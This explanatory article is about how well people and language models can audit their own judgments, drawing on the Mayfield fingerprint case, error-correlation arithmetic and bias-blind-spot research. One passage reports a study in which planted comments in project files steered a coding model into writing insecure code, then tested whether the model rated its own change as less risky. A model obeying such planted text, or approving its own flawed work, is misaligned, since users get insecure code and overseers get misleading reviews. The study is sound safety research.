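# How well people and language models can audit their own judgments, and how self-review inherits bias

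## What is a self-audit, and when does a second look tell you anything?

In a self-audit, a person or computer program reviews its own judgment for errors or bias. A doctor does this when reconsidering a diagnosis, and a chatbot does it when asked to double-check its answer. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people do this. Computer scientists now run similar experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies increasingly use these models to check the models' own work. In both settings, the practical question is how much a self-audit that finds nothing wrong should raise confidence in the work.

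A well-documented case comes from fingerprint examination. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people, and Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a plastic bag of detonators. On March 19, the FBI Laboratory declared that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. According to the US Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6 and released him two weeks later, after Spanish police had traced the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

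The FBI had a chance to catch the error. On April 13 the Spanish laboratory reported that its own comparison was negative. Two of the FBI examiners said they then took another look at the match, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that they never asked why the Spanish laboratory doubted it. Within two days the FBI laboratory was telling investigators that it was "absolutely confident". The examiners were reviewing their own work, but that alone may not explain why the second look failed, because Kenneth Moses, an outside examiner whom a court later appointed to review the print independently, also attributed it to Mayfield. The two men's fingerprints were extraordinarily similar, with as many as ten ridge details lining up. Moses had never seen or read of two people who shared even eight.

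Software companies now run a similar check every day. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a program with little supervision. When it finishes a task, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it becomes part of the program. Companies often then ask a model, sometimes the same one that wrote the change, whether the change is sound. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They planted comments in a project's files, worded as if the maintainers had written them, that steered the model toward insecure code. In the cases where the model followed a planted comment, they then asked it how risky its change was and whether to approve it.

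Such reviews are common. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that teams of agents review nearly every pull request in the company, though a human still decides on approval. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes an October 2026 account of the Claude Code team's practice, which says that Claude reviews and fixes most changes at least once before anyone asks a human to look. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* reports that more than one in five reviews on the code-hosting site involves an agent.

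These reviews do find faults. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the agents started reviewing, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But those figures count only what the reviewers flagged, so they leave out any fault that both the writer and the checker missed. Similarly, the Mayfield error did not appear in the FBI's records until another police force found a better match.

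The author is whoever produced a judgment, and the reviewer is whoever checks it. In a self-audit they are the same. Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the judges being tested. Researchers who study fingerprint examiners have ground truth because they collected the prints themselves and know whose finger made each one. Khullar and colleagues had it for part of their work because they could run a project's tests on a patch to see whether it passed.

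A random error, such as a miscounted ridge, has no consistent direction and would probably not recur if the judge started afresh, whereas a bias is a tendency to err in one direction. The FBI examiners charted 15 points of agreement between the Madrid print and Mayfield's finger, but five of them corresponded to nothing on the finger that had actually left the print. All five mistakes favored a match. The Inspector General's office concluded that the examiners had reasoned backward, reading features of Mayfield's clear print into blurred parts of the Madrid print. A second look often catches random errors, because the same slip rarely happens twice in the same place, but it is less likely to catch errors caused by a bias, because the bias is usually still there.

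### What a reader needs to know about language models

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict what text comes next. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, a computer repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts a huge body of text well, and that text includes its writers' mistakes and prejudices. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using sample answers and ratings of the model's own answers, so that the model responds helpfully to questions and instructions. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so every copy of the model uses the same weights in every conversation.

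The text that the model has in front of it, called its context, changes from one conversation to the next. A conversation consists of user turns, which contain the user's questions and documents, and assistant turns, which contain the model's replies. The model can consult what it wrote earlier only if that text is still in its context.

A user who wants a language model to review its own work can choose whether the model sees that it wrote the work, a choice rarely available with human reviewers. The user can ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, where the work appears in an assistant turn as the model's own reply. Or the user can open a fresh context, meaning a new session without the earlier conversation, and paste the work into a user turn as if it came from anywhere. In the fresh context, the model has no record of having written the work, but it still reviews it with the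 same weights that produced it.

### The arithmetic of checking

The value of a second look depends on how often each judge errs and on whether the two err on the same cases. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the exact relation for pairs of language models. The same relation holds for two people, or for one person judging on two occasions.

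Take a list of claims that are all false, and let two judges accept or reject each one. Write E1 = 1 when the first judge accepts a claim, which is an error, and E1 = 0 when the judge rejects it. Define E2 in the same way for the second judge. The averages of E1 and E2 over the list are the error rates p1 and p2. The product E1·E2 equals 1 only when both judges accept the same false claim, so its average is the rate of shared error, the quantity of interest. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

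Cov(E1, E2) = P(both accept) − p1·p2

The error correlation, ρ, is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For a quantity that is always 0 or 1 the square equals the quantity itself, so the variance is p − p², or p(1−p), and the standard deviation is the square root of that. Substituting and rearranging gives

P(both accept) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance if the two judges erred independently. The second is the extra overlap that occurs because they tend to err on the same claims.

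Suppose the author and the reviewer would each accept 20 of 100 false claims. Then p1 and p2 are both 0.2, each square root is 0.4, and the rate of shared error is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. To work out how informative the reviewer's approval is, suppose also that the list contains 400 true claims, all of which both accept. Before any review, the author accepts 420 claims, of which 20 (4.8%) are false.

| Error correlation ρ | False claims both accept | Author's 20 errors that the reviewer catches | False claims among those both accept |
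|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 4.8% |

In the bottom row, the user learns nothing from the review, because the work is exactly as likely to be wrong after approval as before it. The reviewers in the top and bottom rows are equally accurate, so testing them separately would show no difference. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of language-model judges. At that correlation, the reviewer in this example would miss about 10 of the 20 errors.

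The judges' errors can be highly correlated even if neither judge knows of the other. Suppose 75 of the 100 false claims are easy and neither judge ever accepts them, while the other 25 are deceptive and each judge accepts any one of them with probability 0.8. Each judge still accepts 20 claims on average, but now an average of 25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16 are accepted by both, and ρ is 0.75. The judges decide independently on each deceptive claim, so the correlation comes entirely from the same claims being deceptive to both.

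The rate of shared errors cannot exceed the smaller of the two judges' error rates, because each shared error is an error by both judges. If the reviewer accepts only 5 false claims in 100, then at most 5 of the author's 20 errors can survive, however alike the two judges are. (With such unequal rates, ρ cannot reach 1, which would require both judges to err on exactly the same claims. Its maximum here is about 0.46.) So an accurate reviewer can catch more errors than an independent one. A reviewer who accepts half of all false claims, independently of the author, leaves 10 of the 20 errors in place, while one who accepts only 10 in 100, with a correlation of 0.3, leaves between 5 and 6. Gorbett and colleagues make the same point about choosing a more diverse reviewer, where the loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in independence if the new reviewer errs more often.

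This ceiling is little help in a self-audit. Unless the judge has learned something or tries harder the second time, its error rate is about the same both times, so under this ceiling the second look could repeat every error in the first. Being stricter has its own drawback. A reviewer who rejects everything shares no errors with anyone but also rejects all the true claims, which the formula doesn't account for.

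Figures from *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) fit this arithmetic. Ulery and colleagues had 72 examiners each compare 25 pairs of prints again about seven months after first comparing them, without telling them the pairs were repeats. For 226 of these pairs, the examiner had originally declared that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. The examiners repeated 68 of those errors, so a blind second look at their own work caught about 70%. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have caught 81%.

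When both error rates equal p, the share of errors that a reviewer catches simplifies to (1−p)(1−ρ). These examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of the true matches they compared in the first round, which puts ρ at roughly 0.23 for an examiner rechecking their own work and 0.11 for a colleague. Part of the difference comes from skill, since a minority of examiners made a disproportionate share of these errors and a colleague picked at random would probably be better. Many of the errors counted as caught were also not corrected. Only 47 of the 226 pairs became correct matches on the second look, and examiners changed most of the others to "inconclusive". Still, the self-audit exposed most of the errors it could have exposed. False matches, like the one in the Mayfield case, were too rare for a similar estimate. The examiners rechecked four and repeated none.

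### Authorship effect and inherited bias

The examiners in that study did not know that the work was their own, whereas the FBI examiners in 2004 knew and had already committed themselves. This difference matters because a reviewer can miss an error for two separate reasons.

One is the authorship effect, a change in how a reviewer treats a piece of work that comes only from the work being, or seeming to be, the reviewer's own. In people, it might come from pride, commitment, or the bias blind spot, which is the tendency to see bias more readily in other people's judgments than in one's own. To test for it, researchers hold the work fixed and change only its apparent author. Khullar and colleagues did this by showing a model the same patch once in an assistant turn, as its own earlier reply, and once in a user turn of a fresh context. If the model rates the patch as safer in the assistant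 turn, the difference cannot come from the patch.

The other is inherited bias, a tendency to make the same errors as the author because both have the same weights, training data or teacher. It does not depend on who seems to have written the work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model acting as judge that marks another model's wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same answer. Some claims would deceive almost anyone, whatever their training, and a high ρ alone does not distinguish those errors from mistakes that two judges learned from the same source.

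The Mayfield case does not cleanly separate the two causes. Moses had no stake in the FBI's match, which counts against a pure authorship effect, but he knew what the FBI had concluded. In the FBI laboratory's standard procedure, the second examiner also knows the first one's conclusion. The FBI has since adopted blind verification for its riskiest comparisons, which withholds that conclusion from the second examiner, as the inspector general's office reported in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011).

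The two kinds of failure are easier to separate in a language model than in a person, and the remedy depends on which one occurred. Suppose a coding agent writes a patch with a security hole and approves it when asked in the same conversation. The same model then reviews the patch in a fresh context, where it is presented as a stranger's work. If the model flags the hole there, the failure was an authorship effect, and hiding the authorship fixes it. If the model approves the patch again, it may do so in a hundred fresh contexts, and only a reviewer with different knowledge, or a test that runs the code, is likely to find the hole.

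## Do professionals notice bias in their own judgments?

To correct a bias by reviewing a judgment, a person must first suspect that the judgment might be biased. Pronin, Lin and Ross argued in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) that people seldom do, and tested this in three studies.

In the first survey, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, such as the tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. The descriptions used the word "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated how strongly they showed each tendency and how strongly the average American did. They gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75.

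That gap could be accurate, since students at a selective university may reason better than most people. So Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. This gap could not be accurate for everyone, because a class cannot on average be less biased than its average member. The students still rated themselves as less biased, at 5.05 against 5.85 for their classmates, but the gap was smaller than before and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases.

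The students claimed no such advantage over others for procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. People usually become aware of these failings, for example when they miss a deadline. In a third survey, 76 travelers at San Francisco airport similarly thought themselves less prone than other travelers to biases that people rarely notice in themselves, and about equally prone to the rest. But the biases that people rarely notice were mostly also the embarrassing ones, and the claimed advantage correlated more strongly with how embarrassing a bias was (0.70) than with how rarely people notice it (0.42). The surveys therefore can't show whether people fail to see these biases in themselves or dislike admitting to them.

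Pronin and colleagues also questioned people who had just shown a bias. They asked 91 Stanford students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people consistently overrate themselves in this way, and were asked how the most accurate measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said that such measures would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest.

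Some of those who stood by their self-ratings may have been right. If the group was typical of Stanford, about 45 of the 91 were above the student median, so at least 34 of the 79 had overrated themselves. Since 19 admitted it, at least 15 were wrong and denied it, but the experiment can't show which ones.

The experiment that comes closest to a self-audit gave 20 pairs of strangers a sham test of social intelligence. The experimenter gave a high score to one randomly chosen member of each pair and a low score to the other. Each person then rated the test's validity on a seven-point scale. In 15 of the pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid than the low scorer did, with averages of 4.53 and 2.13. The participants then read a description of this self-serving bias, saw both people's scores and ratings, and judged how much each person's score had influenced their opinion of the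 test. In those 15 pairs, they rated the influence at an average of 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

Because the scores were random, the bias was certainly there, at least in the group as a whole. Participants conceded a fair amount of it, rating their own bias at 3.57 on a scale that starts at 1. The gap between their ratings of themselves and their partners came almost entirely from the high scorers, who rated their partners' bias at 5.00 and their own at 3.67. When Pronin and colleagues asked about a "self-protective" tendency instead of the score's influence, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

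### What professionals believe about their own bias

Unlike the people discussed so far, professionals have training that might help them notice bias in their judgments. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners, who analyze physical evidence for investigators and courts. Of these, 71% saw bias as a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, 52% in their own field, and 26% in their own judgments.

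In principle, those answers could all be right. If a quarter of the examiners in a field were biased and knew it, half of their colleagues might reasonably worry about the field. The examiners' estimates of their own accuracy are harder to defend, since 148 of them (37%) said they were 100% accurate. In the fingerprint experiment by Ulery and colleagues, 85% of the 169 examiners in the first round wrongly excluded at least one true match in about 100 comparisons.

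The experiment and survey groups are not quite comparable, because Ulery and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs and the survey included other kinds of forensic work. Some examiners may also have counted only false matches as errors. Charlton (2011), in *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?*, notes that people sometimes define error this way. False matches were rare in the experiment, with six in the first round. An examiner who has never made a false match may therefore be truthful in reporting no errors, as they understand the question, while regularly missing true matches.

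Zapf, Kukucka and colleagues (2018) put similar questions to 1,099 mental health professionals who evaluate people for courts, for example to assess whether a defendant is fit to stand trial. These evaluators also acknowledged bias in their peers' judgments more often than in their own. More experienced evaluators were less likely to see bias as a concern.

Judges seem to see themselves similarly. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked US federal magistrate judges how often higher courts overturned their decisions, compared with those of the other judges in the room. About 88% placed themselves in the better half. As with the Stanford classmates, they cannot all be right, though being overturned is only loosely related to bias.

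What these professionals believe about remedies affects whether they ask for help, so it may matter more than what they believe about themselves. In the survey of forensic examiners, 71% thought that conscious effort reduces bias, and most of the mental health evaluators agreed. In *Forensic Clinicians' Understanding of Bias*, MacLean and Neal tested such beliefs by mixing invented biases and remedies in with real ones. According to Palo Alto University's *Fairness among clinicians*, which summarizes the research, most of the psychologists could tell the real biases from the invented ones, and they did not claim to use the invented remedies, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever the survey offered. But nearly all of them endorsed introspection as an effective way to reduce bias, which earlier research had found to be ineffective.

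In the survey by Kukucka and colleagues, 36% of examiners with training about bias expressed concern about their own judgments, compared with 12% of those without. This suggests that training makes examiners more willing to admit bias, but nobody had assigned the training at random, and examiners who already worried about bias may have been the ones who signed up. Many had also taken courses taught by the researchers who ran the survey, so they probably knew which answer their teachers would think correct. And admitting to bias in general doesn't help an examiner find the particular report it has affected. To show that training improves self-audit, researchers would have to assign it at random and then count errors.

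All of these surveys measure what professionals believe about their judgments, not the mistakes they make, so they can't show whether an examiner who says "my judgments are not biased" is wrong.

### What happens when the context changes

Researchers can test whether professionals notice bias in their own judgments by giving them a case they have already decided, without telling them so, and changing something that should make no difference. Charlton and two colleagues tested five fingerprint experts this way, using pairs of prints that the same experts had earlier declared a match. They told the experts that the prints were the ones the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case, and instructed them to disregard this and look only at the prints. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that only one expert still declared a match, three said the prints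 did not match, and one could not decide.

This is the most direct test of the belief that conscious effort removes bias, because the experts were told to make that effort and four of the five still changed their minds. There was no control group, so some might have changed their minds without the misleading story. Ulery and colleagues provide a rough baseline, since their examiners rechecked prints blind, with no such story, and failed to repeat 31% of the matches they had originally called difficult. Even at that rate, four or more of five experts would change their minds only about 3% of the time. The story therefore probably had an effect, but an examiner would hardly ever encounter such an extreme story at work.

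In *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) tested how routine case information affected the judgments of six fingerprint experts. Each expert received eight pairs of prints from their own old cases, four they had judged to match and four they had judged not to. The head of the expert's laboratory handed over the prints as part of an "assessment project", so the experts did not know they were reviewing their own work. Half of the pairs came with no information about the case, and the other half came with a hint that contradicted the expert's earlier decision. For an earlier match, the hint might be that the suspect was in police custody at the time of the crime, and for an earlier exclusion, that the suspect had confessed. Two other experts, each with more than 20 years' experience, had confirmed beforehand that all the original decisions were correct.

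The experts changed 4 of the 24 decisions that came with a hint and 2 of the 24 that came without one. The often-quoted figure of 17% comes from the decisions with a hint. Charlton's thesis gives every result.

| Expert's earlier decision | Hint about the case | Judgments | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 12 | 1 |
| Match | Suspect innocent | 12 | 4 |
| No match | None | 12 | 1 |
| No match | Suspect guilty | 12 | 0 |

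These numbers are so small that, even if the hints had made no difference, at least four of the six changes would have fallen on hinted pairs about one time in three. One expert made two of the four changes that followed a hint, and two of the six experts changed nothing. The 8% rate without hints is close to the roughly 10% of decisions that examiners changed in the much larger study by Ulery and colleagues, so about half of the 17% may be ordinary inconsistency. Dror and Rosenthal (2008), in *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, later put the consistency of such experts at 89%, again based on only six people.

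The direction of the changes affects how the result applies to cases like Mayfield's. All four changes after a hint were away from a match, three to an exclusion and one to "cannot decide". No expert changed an exclusion to a match after hearing of a confession or anything else suggesting guilt. Charlton suggests that examiners need less evidence to exclude a suspect than to identify one, which would make it easier to overturn a match than to produce one. An experiment this small could easily have missed a weaker effect in the other direction.

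Larger and better-controlled studies support the general finding. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment on the computer system that searches a database for fingerprints resembling one from a crime scene and ranks the candidates by similarity. The researchers shuffled the ranking before giving the list to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Because the order was random, differences between the prints can't explain this. The paper also cites a study in which DNA analysts reached different opinions of the same sample if they knew that a suspect had accepted a plea bargain, and similar results from toxicology and bloodstain analysis.

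Their own experiment suggests that such influences may not affect the final decision. They asked 149 members of the public to compare a face from a security camera with three candidates, each with a randomly assigned computer "confidence score". Participants rated the face with the highest score as more similar to the perpetrator's than the face with the lowest, by 4.21 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale, but they were no more likely to pick it as the perpetrator. When a candidate was shown with a criminal record instead of a score, participants misidentified that candidate most often.

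These experiments establish that irrelevant information can change a professional's judgment, but not whether the professional notices. Dror and Charlton did not report asking their experts what had influenced them, and an expert who changed a decision might have said, if asked, that the alibi had influenced it. The connection to the blind spot comes from comparing examiners in the surveys, who saw little cause for concern about themselves, with examiners in the experiments, who turned out to be susceptible. No one appears to have both surveyed and tested the same examiners.

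Charlton recounts a case in which a whole profession failed to notice its own bias. Laboratory technicians used to count blood cells by eye, and their teachers told them that correct counts would stay within a certain range. When researchers introduced a more accurate photographic method, they discovered that technicians had for years reported counts that varied less than real blood samples can. The technicians saw what they expected to see, and a technician who repeated a count to check it would have brought the same expectation to it.

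*A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert* (2025) argues from research of this kind that self-awareness is not enough and that evaluators need structured procedures imposed from outside, such as controlling the order in which they see information. It also lists mistaken beliefs that keep experts from accepting this, including the belief that bias affects only unethical or incompetent practitioners. Dror and Charlton's experiment counts against that belief, since all of its experts were certified and had passed proficiency tests, and their superiors considered them competent.

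### Doctors' ratings of their own skill

Medicine has a longer record of comparing professionals' self-assessments with their performance, because many licensing systems rely on doctors to identify gaps in their own knowledge. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviews studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an examination, a simulated patient or an audit of records. Seventeen studies met the review's criteria and yielded 20 comparisons. Thirteen of these showed little, no or an inverse relationship between self-ratings and the outside measure. In the other seven, doctors who rated themselves higher also tended to perform better.

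One of the 13 involved 50 Australian general practitioners, who rated their understanding of terms from evidence-based medicine and then explained the terms to an interviewer who had not seen the ratings. Their explanations rarely showed as much understanding as they had claimed, and never showed more. In another, 62 trainee doctors predicted how well they would appraise a journal article, and their predictions correlated at only 0.15 with their scores. One study with a favorable result involved 48 doctors in the United States. Those who thought they were good at working across languages and cultures had more satisfied patients.

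One of the seven favorable results was mixed. Doctors who rated themselves as sensitive to patients' emotional troubles did diagnose such troubles more often, but those who believed they were better at detecting hidden emotions were less accurate than their colleagues.

Davis and colleagues describe the quality of this evidence as suboptimal, and it may make doctors look worse than they are. Only three of the studies used closely matching questions for the self-rating and the outside measure, so a weak relationship between the two may partly reflect that they measured different things. Many samples were small, and small studies can miss modest relationships. The outside measures also had faults. One study compared surgeons' opinions of their own teaching with the opinions of their trainees, who are not neutral judges.

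Several of the studies found that self-ratings were least accurate among the least skilled and the most confident doctors. Luck explains some of this pattern. Test scores depend partly on chance, so the lowest scorers include some doctors who had a bad day, and an accurate opinion of their own ability will look like overconfidence next to that day's score. The review also found that the share of poor results did not seem to depend on training or experience, which is harder to explain away. If practice taught doctors to judge themselves, senior doctors should have done better.

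This evidence is about competence rather than bias. A doctor can know how good they are at diagnosis and still be swayed by a colleague's opinion in the referral letter. But the review suggests that professionals have no reliable general impression of their own performance to draw on when asked whether they are biased.

### Judging one case at a time

Eva and Regehr, who study medical education, have argued that researchers were asking people for the wrong kind of judgment. Doctors seldom need to know whether they are in the top third of their profession, but they do need to know whether to prescribe a drug now or look up the dose first. Eva and Regehr call the overall rating "self-assessment" and the moment-by-moment awareness "self-monitoring". *Exploring the Divergence Between Self-Assessment and Self-Monitoring* (2011) measured both in the same people. Participants rated their overall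 ability in a subject and then answered questions on it, with the option of deferring any they were unsure of. The overall ratings predicted their performance poorly, as in most earlier research. But whether they knew an answer was closely related to whether they deferred the question, how long they took to decide, and how confident they were in the answers they gave.

The fingerprint examiners tested by Ulery and colleagues showed the same ability in professional work. They rated the difficulty of each comparison as they made it. On the recheck, they repeated 92% of the matches they had rated easy or medium, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. For exclusions, the figures were 88% and 70%. The ratings were even better at predicting whether another examiner would reach the same decision, which happened for 85% of the easier matches and 55% of the difficult ones. The examiners therefore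 had a fair idea of which of their decisions were less reliable, and Ulery and colleagues suggest that laboratories could use the ratings to choose which decisions to check.

Bias also seems to do the most harm in difficult cases. In Dror and Charlton's experiment, five of the six changed decisions involved pairs that the two outside experts had rated difficult. Stewart and Kukucka report that irrelevant information had a stronger effect on judgments of difficult fingerprints than of easy ones, and that the same was true of incomplete bite marks and inconclusive polygraph charts. An examiner who asks for help whenever a comparison feels hard would therefore ask in many of the cases where bias is most harmful, even without noticing any bias.

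This kind of self-monitoring has a limit. Ulery and colleagues found that, among the true matches examiners had wrongly excluded, difficulty ratings did not predict which errors the examiners would repeat. A sense of difficulty seems to come from borderline evidence, which a judge might decide differently on another day. It is less useful against a bias, which can lead the judge to the same error every time.

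## Why does looking inward miss the bias?

A biased comparison often feels no different from a fair one, even though people can feel when a comparison is difficult. An influential explanation, from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), is that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. They know what they concluded, but when asked why, they mostly give a plausible theory of why anyone would conclude it.

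In one experiment, shoppers examined four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked directly. Any difference in quality that shoppers gave as a reason must have been imaginary.

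People will even explain judgments they never made. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2012 survey in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked people how far they agreed with moral statements. The researchers then secretly reversed some of the statements, so that a person who had called an action wrong now appeared to have called it permissible. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of their original opinion. Psychologists call this choice blindness and have also found it in choices between faces, political positions, investments, tastes and smells.

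Some of these participants may have had no firm opinion, or may have forgotten their answer. Choice blindness also does not prove that people are wrong about the reasons for their real choices. But it does show that people can give a convincing reason for a judgment whether or not that reason played any part in it. So an examiner who asks "why did I call this a match?" and finds a good answer has learned little about whether something else influenced the decision.

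### Judging oneself by thoughts and others by behavior

Most biases operate without the person's awareness, so someone who searches their own thoughts and motives for signs of bias finds none, and takes this as evidence of being unbiased. Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, argues that people trust introspection too much, and calls this the introspection illusion. When they judge someone else, they look instead at what that person did and who stood to gain. Doctors, for example, recognize that gifts from drug companies influence other doctors, but think that they themselves resist the influence.

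Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, tested this account. In one experiment, participants read descriptions of biases and rated either their own susceptibility or other people's. They also reported how much they had looked for revealing thoughts and motives, and how much they had considered how people generally behave. Those rating themselves relied more on thoughts and motives, while those rating others relied more on general behavior. Part of the difference may be that people can't read each other's minds, but they also seem to give their own thoughts more weight as evidence. Pronin reports that the blind spot persisted even when participants had detailed access to someone else's thoughts.

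The result has not held up well. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, put the same questions to 404 people and found that they relied more on general behavior even when judging themselves. The preference was slightly weaker for themselves than for others, as the theory predicts, but it explained only about 1% of the variation in the size of people's blind spots. Both experiments also depend on people's reports of how they arrived at their ratings, which is the kind of report that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted.

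In *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005) asked some of their 99 Cornell students to predict how likely they were, compared with other students, to experience six events, such as receiving an attractive job offer or developing lung cancer. These students then judged how much wishful thinking had influenced their predictions. A second group made the same judgment about the predictions of a student in the first group. The remaining students judged predictions that they, or the average student, might make if asked.

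The students saw the least wishful thinking in predictions they had just made, though they more readily admitted that their predictions in general might be biased. This is discouraging for self-audit, in which people review specific judgments they have already made. When judging another student's predictions, the students also saw more bias the further those predictions departed from what people expected a typical student to say (a correlation of 0.45), but there was no such relationship when they judged their own (−0.01). This second finding is less certain, because each correlation comes from only about 25 students and the difference between them could be due to chance.

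### Disagreement as a sign of the other side's bias

When people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so both should check their work, but often they don't. One theory in psychology is that people tend to assume they see the world as it is, which is called naive realism. Someone who assumes this expects any reasonable person with the same facts to agree with them. If another person disagrees, they first suppose that the other person lacks some information. If the other person turns out to have the same facts, they conclude that the other person is biased.

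Pronin describes a study in which American students considered possible responses to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The more another student's opinion differed from their own, the more biased they thought that student was. Similarly, students who opposed the invasion of Iraq were more likely than its supporters to think that self-interest had influenced the president's decision. Ehrlinger and colleagues found that people tend to regard their own personal experience of an issue as a source of insight and an opponent's as a source of bias.

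These studies can't show which side was more biased, and some of the accusations may have been correct. But both sides can reason this way at once, and then neither checks its own work. The FBI examiners' failure to ask about the Spanish laboratory's doubts fits the theory, although one case can't establish the cause.

The blind spot may make people less willing to learn from others. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, asked 178 people to estimate the weights of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each estimate, participants saw what they believed was another person's guess and could revise their own. Those who claimed to be the least biased compared with others relied less on the other person's guess.

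### Reviewing one's own arguments

People may also review their own arguments less critically than other people's. To test this, Trouche and colleagues disguised people's own arguments as someone else's. They gave 237 Americans, recruited online, five logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer to each puzzle and wrote an argument for it. They then saw each puzzle again, with an answer and argument attributed to "another participant", and could change their answer.

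For one puzzle, the researchers told participants they had chosen an answer they had not chosen, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's. Afterward, 53% of participants said they had noticed the switch. Of those who had not, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments they had written for wrong answers, but only 41% of those for right answers. In a second experiment with 174 people, participants who missed the switch rejected 58% of their own arguments, including 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

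The second experiment also included an ordinary self-audit. Before the switch, participants gave a quick answer to each puzzle, then wrote an argument for it and could change it. This review did not improve their average score across all five puzzles, which was 2.9 both before and after. On the puzzle that the researchers later switched, participants changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

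Trouche and colleagues call this pattern selective laziness, since people reason more carefully about other people's arguments than about their own. One objection is that the results exclude the participants who noticed the switch, about half the total. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that these participants tended to be better at the puzzles, so those who remained may not have been paying much attention.

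A more serious problem is that the switch changed more than the apparent author. Participants now believed they had given a different answer, so they disagreed with the argument they were reading. They also saw two answers, exactly one of which was right. Someone choosing between them at random would have rejected their own argument half the time, so the rejection rates of 56% and 58% do not by themselves show that participants judged the arguments very severely. The better evidence is that participants ended up with the right answer 62% of the time in the first experiment and 64% in the second, which is above chance. To isolate the effect of authorship, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the same two answers, with their own argument correctly labeled.

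Trouche and colleagues attribute much of the leniency to people's agreement with the conclusion. They cite earlier research in which people who liked a conclusion barely distinguished good arguments for it from bad ones, even when someone else had written them. If they are right, a colleague who agrees with the conclusion may check an argument as carelessly as its author would. This is a reason to withhold the first examiner's conclusion from the second, as the FBI now does for its riskiest fingerprint comparisons.

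### Does intelligence or knowledge of biases help?

Intelligence does not seem to help people see their own biases. West, Meserve and Stanovich tested this in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012). Mandel and colleagues report that people in the study who did better on measures of ability and reflective thinking had, if anything, larger blind spots. People who claimed to be less biased than others were generally no less biased when they worked through problems designed to reveal bias.

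Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire covering 14 biases and gave it to 661 Americans, 85% of whom rated the average American as clearly more biased than themselves. Blind-spot scores were almost unrelated to general decision-making skill, which they measured in 100 of the participants. People with larger blind spots did somewhat worse on puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer (a correlation of −0.23), and more educated people had smaller blind spots. These results are the opposite of what West and colleagues found, but all of the relationships are weak. Intelligence does not seem to protect people from the blind spot, and it may not worsen it.

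Another possibility is that people who claim to be less biased than others are sometimes right. Mandel and colleagues tested this by giving their 404 participants tasks that measured six biases, then asking them to rate their own and other people's susceptibility to each. More intelligent participants were less prone to three of the biases. But participants with a larger blind spot were less biased in only one case, the halo effect, in which an attractive feature of a person influences judgments of their other qualities. With six tests, a result at least that strong would turn up by chance about 12% of the time.

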